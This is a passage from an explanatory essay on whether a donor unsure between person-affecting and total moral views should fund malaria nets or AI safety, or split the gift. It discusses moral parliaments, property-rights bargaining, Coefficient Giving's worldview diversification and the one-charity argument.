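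Without a third charity, the parliament is less helpful than it looks. Each group values spending 70% of the money on nets and 30% on AI safety exactly as much as the lottery, so neither has a reason to propose that split. If all the delegates vote for their favourite charity, nets win 70 to 30 and get the whole $5,000.

Plant reaches a split more directly, by giving each part of the donor control over a share of the money. Maya would spend $3,500 on nets and $1,500 on AI safety. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops a similar proposal in which the parts can also trade. If Maya's total-view side cares more about her time than her money, it could give up its $1,500 in exchange for all her free evenings. She would then spend those evenings volunteering at an AI safety group and give all $5,000 to nets.

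Plant admits that these bargains can discourage learning about ethics, which is odd because someone who is unsure about ethics should usually want to learn more. If an ethics course would probably move Maya's credences from 70/30 towards 50/50, her person-affecting side would oppose the course because that side would lose money. The outcome can also depend on whether the delegates consider one gift or a lifetime of gifts, and Newberry and Ord know of no practical way to avoid this.

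### Good on one view and best on another

A donor who is unsure which moral view is right should favour a gift that does well on every view they take seriously. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* applies this to work against extinction. If such work is "good but not the best" on person-affecting views, rather than worthless, it looks more valuable however many seats Lewis gives the "person affecting party" in the moral parliament.

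The logic is sound, but it makes almost no difference at Lewis's prices. Of the 124 life-years in AI safety's score for Maya, less than one comes from the person-affecting view.

The same argument applies to nets, and on these figures it is stronger for them. Nets are the best gift on the person-affecting view and are still 18% as good as AI safety on the total view. AI safety is less than 2% as good as nets on the person-affecting view. But nets lose this advantage if the future is very large. When AI safety buys 41,000 life-years on the total view, nets are only 0.2% as good.

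If AI safety is cheap enough, it is the best choice on both moral views. One commenter on Lewis's post assumed the same 10% risk and 1% relative cut in that risk as Eli Lifland, but at a third of the price, or $125 per life saved. The commenter therefore preferred AI safety to fighting poverty, even counting only people alive today. Someone with these beliefs can give to AI safety under any of the three rules without settling the moral question.

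### Why Coefficient Giving funds both

Coefficient Giving deliberately divides its money between causes. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews, each a set of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. They centre on global health and well-being, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the inclusion of animals. When Coefficient Giving set out the policy in 2016, it explained that the worldviews don't have to get equal shares.

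Its main reason for giving to several fields is moral. It doubts there is a neutral scale for comparing, say, animal suffering with humanity's long-term future, so it generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It also expects diminishing returns, because each field has only so many excellent opportunities. Working in several fields also lets it change direction quickly, apply lessons from one field to another and employ people who notice different mistakes.

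Coefficient Giving acknowledges that diversifying its giving will not maximise impact by any single standard. It also presents the opposing argument that an investor who knew which stock would do best would buy only that one, and that philanthropists have less need than investors to hedge because they face nothing like bankruptcy.

Dalva, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Coefficient Giving's increased support for GiveWell is a mistake. He argues that under a wide range of beliefs about AI, biosecurity and other issues, donations to those causes will do much more good over ten years than donations to global health. His argument assumes that results in different fields can be compared, which Coefficient Giving doubts. But that doubt is more convincing when comparing help for people with help for chickens than when comparing bed nets with AI safety, which both save human lives.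 And if two worldviews can't be compared, it is hard to see why either should get 30% of the money instead of 60%. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for dividing the money.

Most of these reasons don't apply to Maya. In the logarithmic model, adding $1 billion to a field that spends $1.5 billion makes the next dollar 40% less effective, while adding $5,000 makes it about 0.0003% less effective. She has no staff to keep open-minded, and she can freely change causes next year. Only the moral reason applies to a gift of any size. Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on a single area.

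### Should Maya split her gift?

The usual argument against splitting starts from the fact that a small gift barely changes how much good the next dollar does. If each dollar does an amount of good *a* at one charity and *b* at another, then giving *x* dollars to the first and the rest to the second does:

*ax* + *b*(5,000 − *x*)

On a graph this is a straight line, so its highest point is at one end. If *a* is larger than *b*, every dollar should go to the first charity. According to *The one charity theorem*, donors who are uncertain, even about their own preferences, should still make their best guess and give everything to that charity.

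Under the expected-value rule, each $1,000 that Maya moves from AI safety to nets reduces the expected total by about ten life-years. Giving 70% to nets and 30% to AI safety would yield 88 life-years instead of 124.

Some donors split their donations because they dislike risk. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, replies that choices for oneself differ from choices for others, and that people helping others should maximise expected welfare. He accepts that there can be good reasons to split, but thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grantmakers, not to typical individuals.

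Sometimes the good a gift does is not proportional to its size. If a small AI safety group needs exactly $2,000 to hold a workshop, the next $3,000 may do more good elsewhere. Donors who think alike can also give a small charity more than it can use well, since 20,000 people in Maya's position would have $100 million between them. Donors therefore have good reason to check how much a group has already raised, but these exceptions don't justify dividing every gift.

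Jeff Kaufman points out in *Give to multiple charities?* that the argument against splitting a donation is weaker when the options are closer in value. If AI safety were 5% better than nets, splitting the money equally would reduce the benefit of Maya's donation by about 2.5%, and she might happily accept that to avoid a painful choice. On her actual figures, an equal split would reduce it by about 20%.

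Lloyd's disagreement is more fundamental, because the theorem assumes that the donor should maximise a single total, and that assumption is false under the property-rights approach. Lloyd admits that the urge to split can be a bias. For example, investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, and they do the reverse when offered four stock funds and one bond fund. But Lloyd finds that, on reflection, the case for splitting between moral views holds up better than the case for splitting between risky investments.

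Maya should therefore decide how to treat her moral uncertainty before she decides whether to split her donations. If she maximises expected value, she should give everything to one charity. If she prefers to divide her giving between the views, she can still make one gift a year, to nets in seven years out of ten and to AI safety in the other three.

### Four donors

Maya needs a rule only because her two moral views favour different gifts. Many donors won't need one, because their beliefs about AI or their distrust of rough estimates will already determine their choice.

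| Whose lives count | Beliefs about AI | Trust in rough estimates | Gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | A 10% risk of catastrophe in about 20 years; another $3 billion would buy a 1% relative cut | Low: assumes the true cost is ten times the estimate | Nets |
| Only people alive now | The same | High: takes the estimate at face value | AI safety |
| Everyone who will ever live | Safety is as expensive as Lewis thought, and every later century will carry a 20% risk | High: takes the estimate at face value | Nets |
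| Everyone who will ever live | Safety is as expensive as Lewis thought, but humanity will be almost safe for good if it survives AI | Moderate: assumes the true cost is 100 times the estimate | AI safety |
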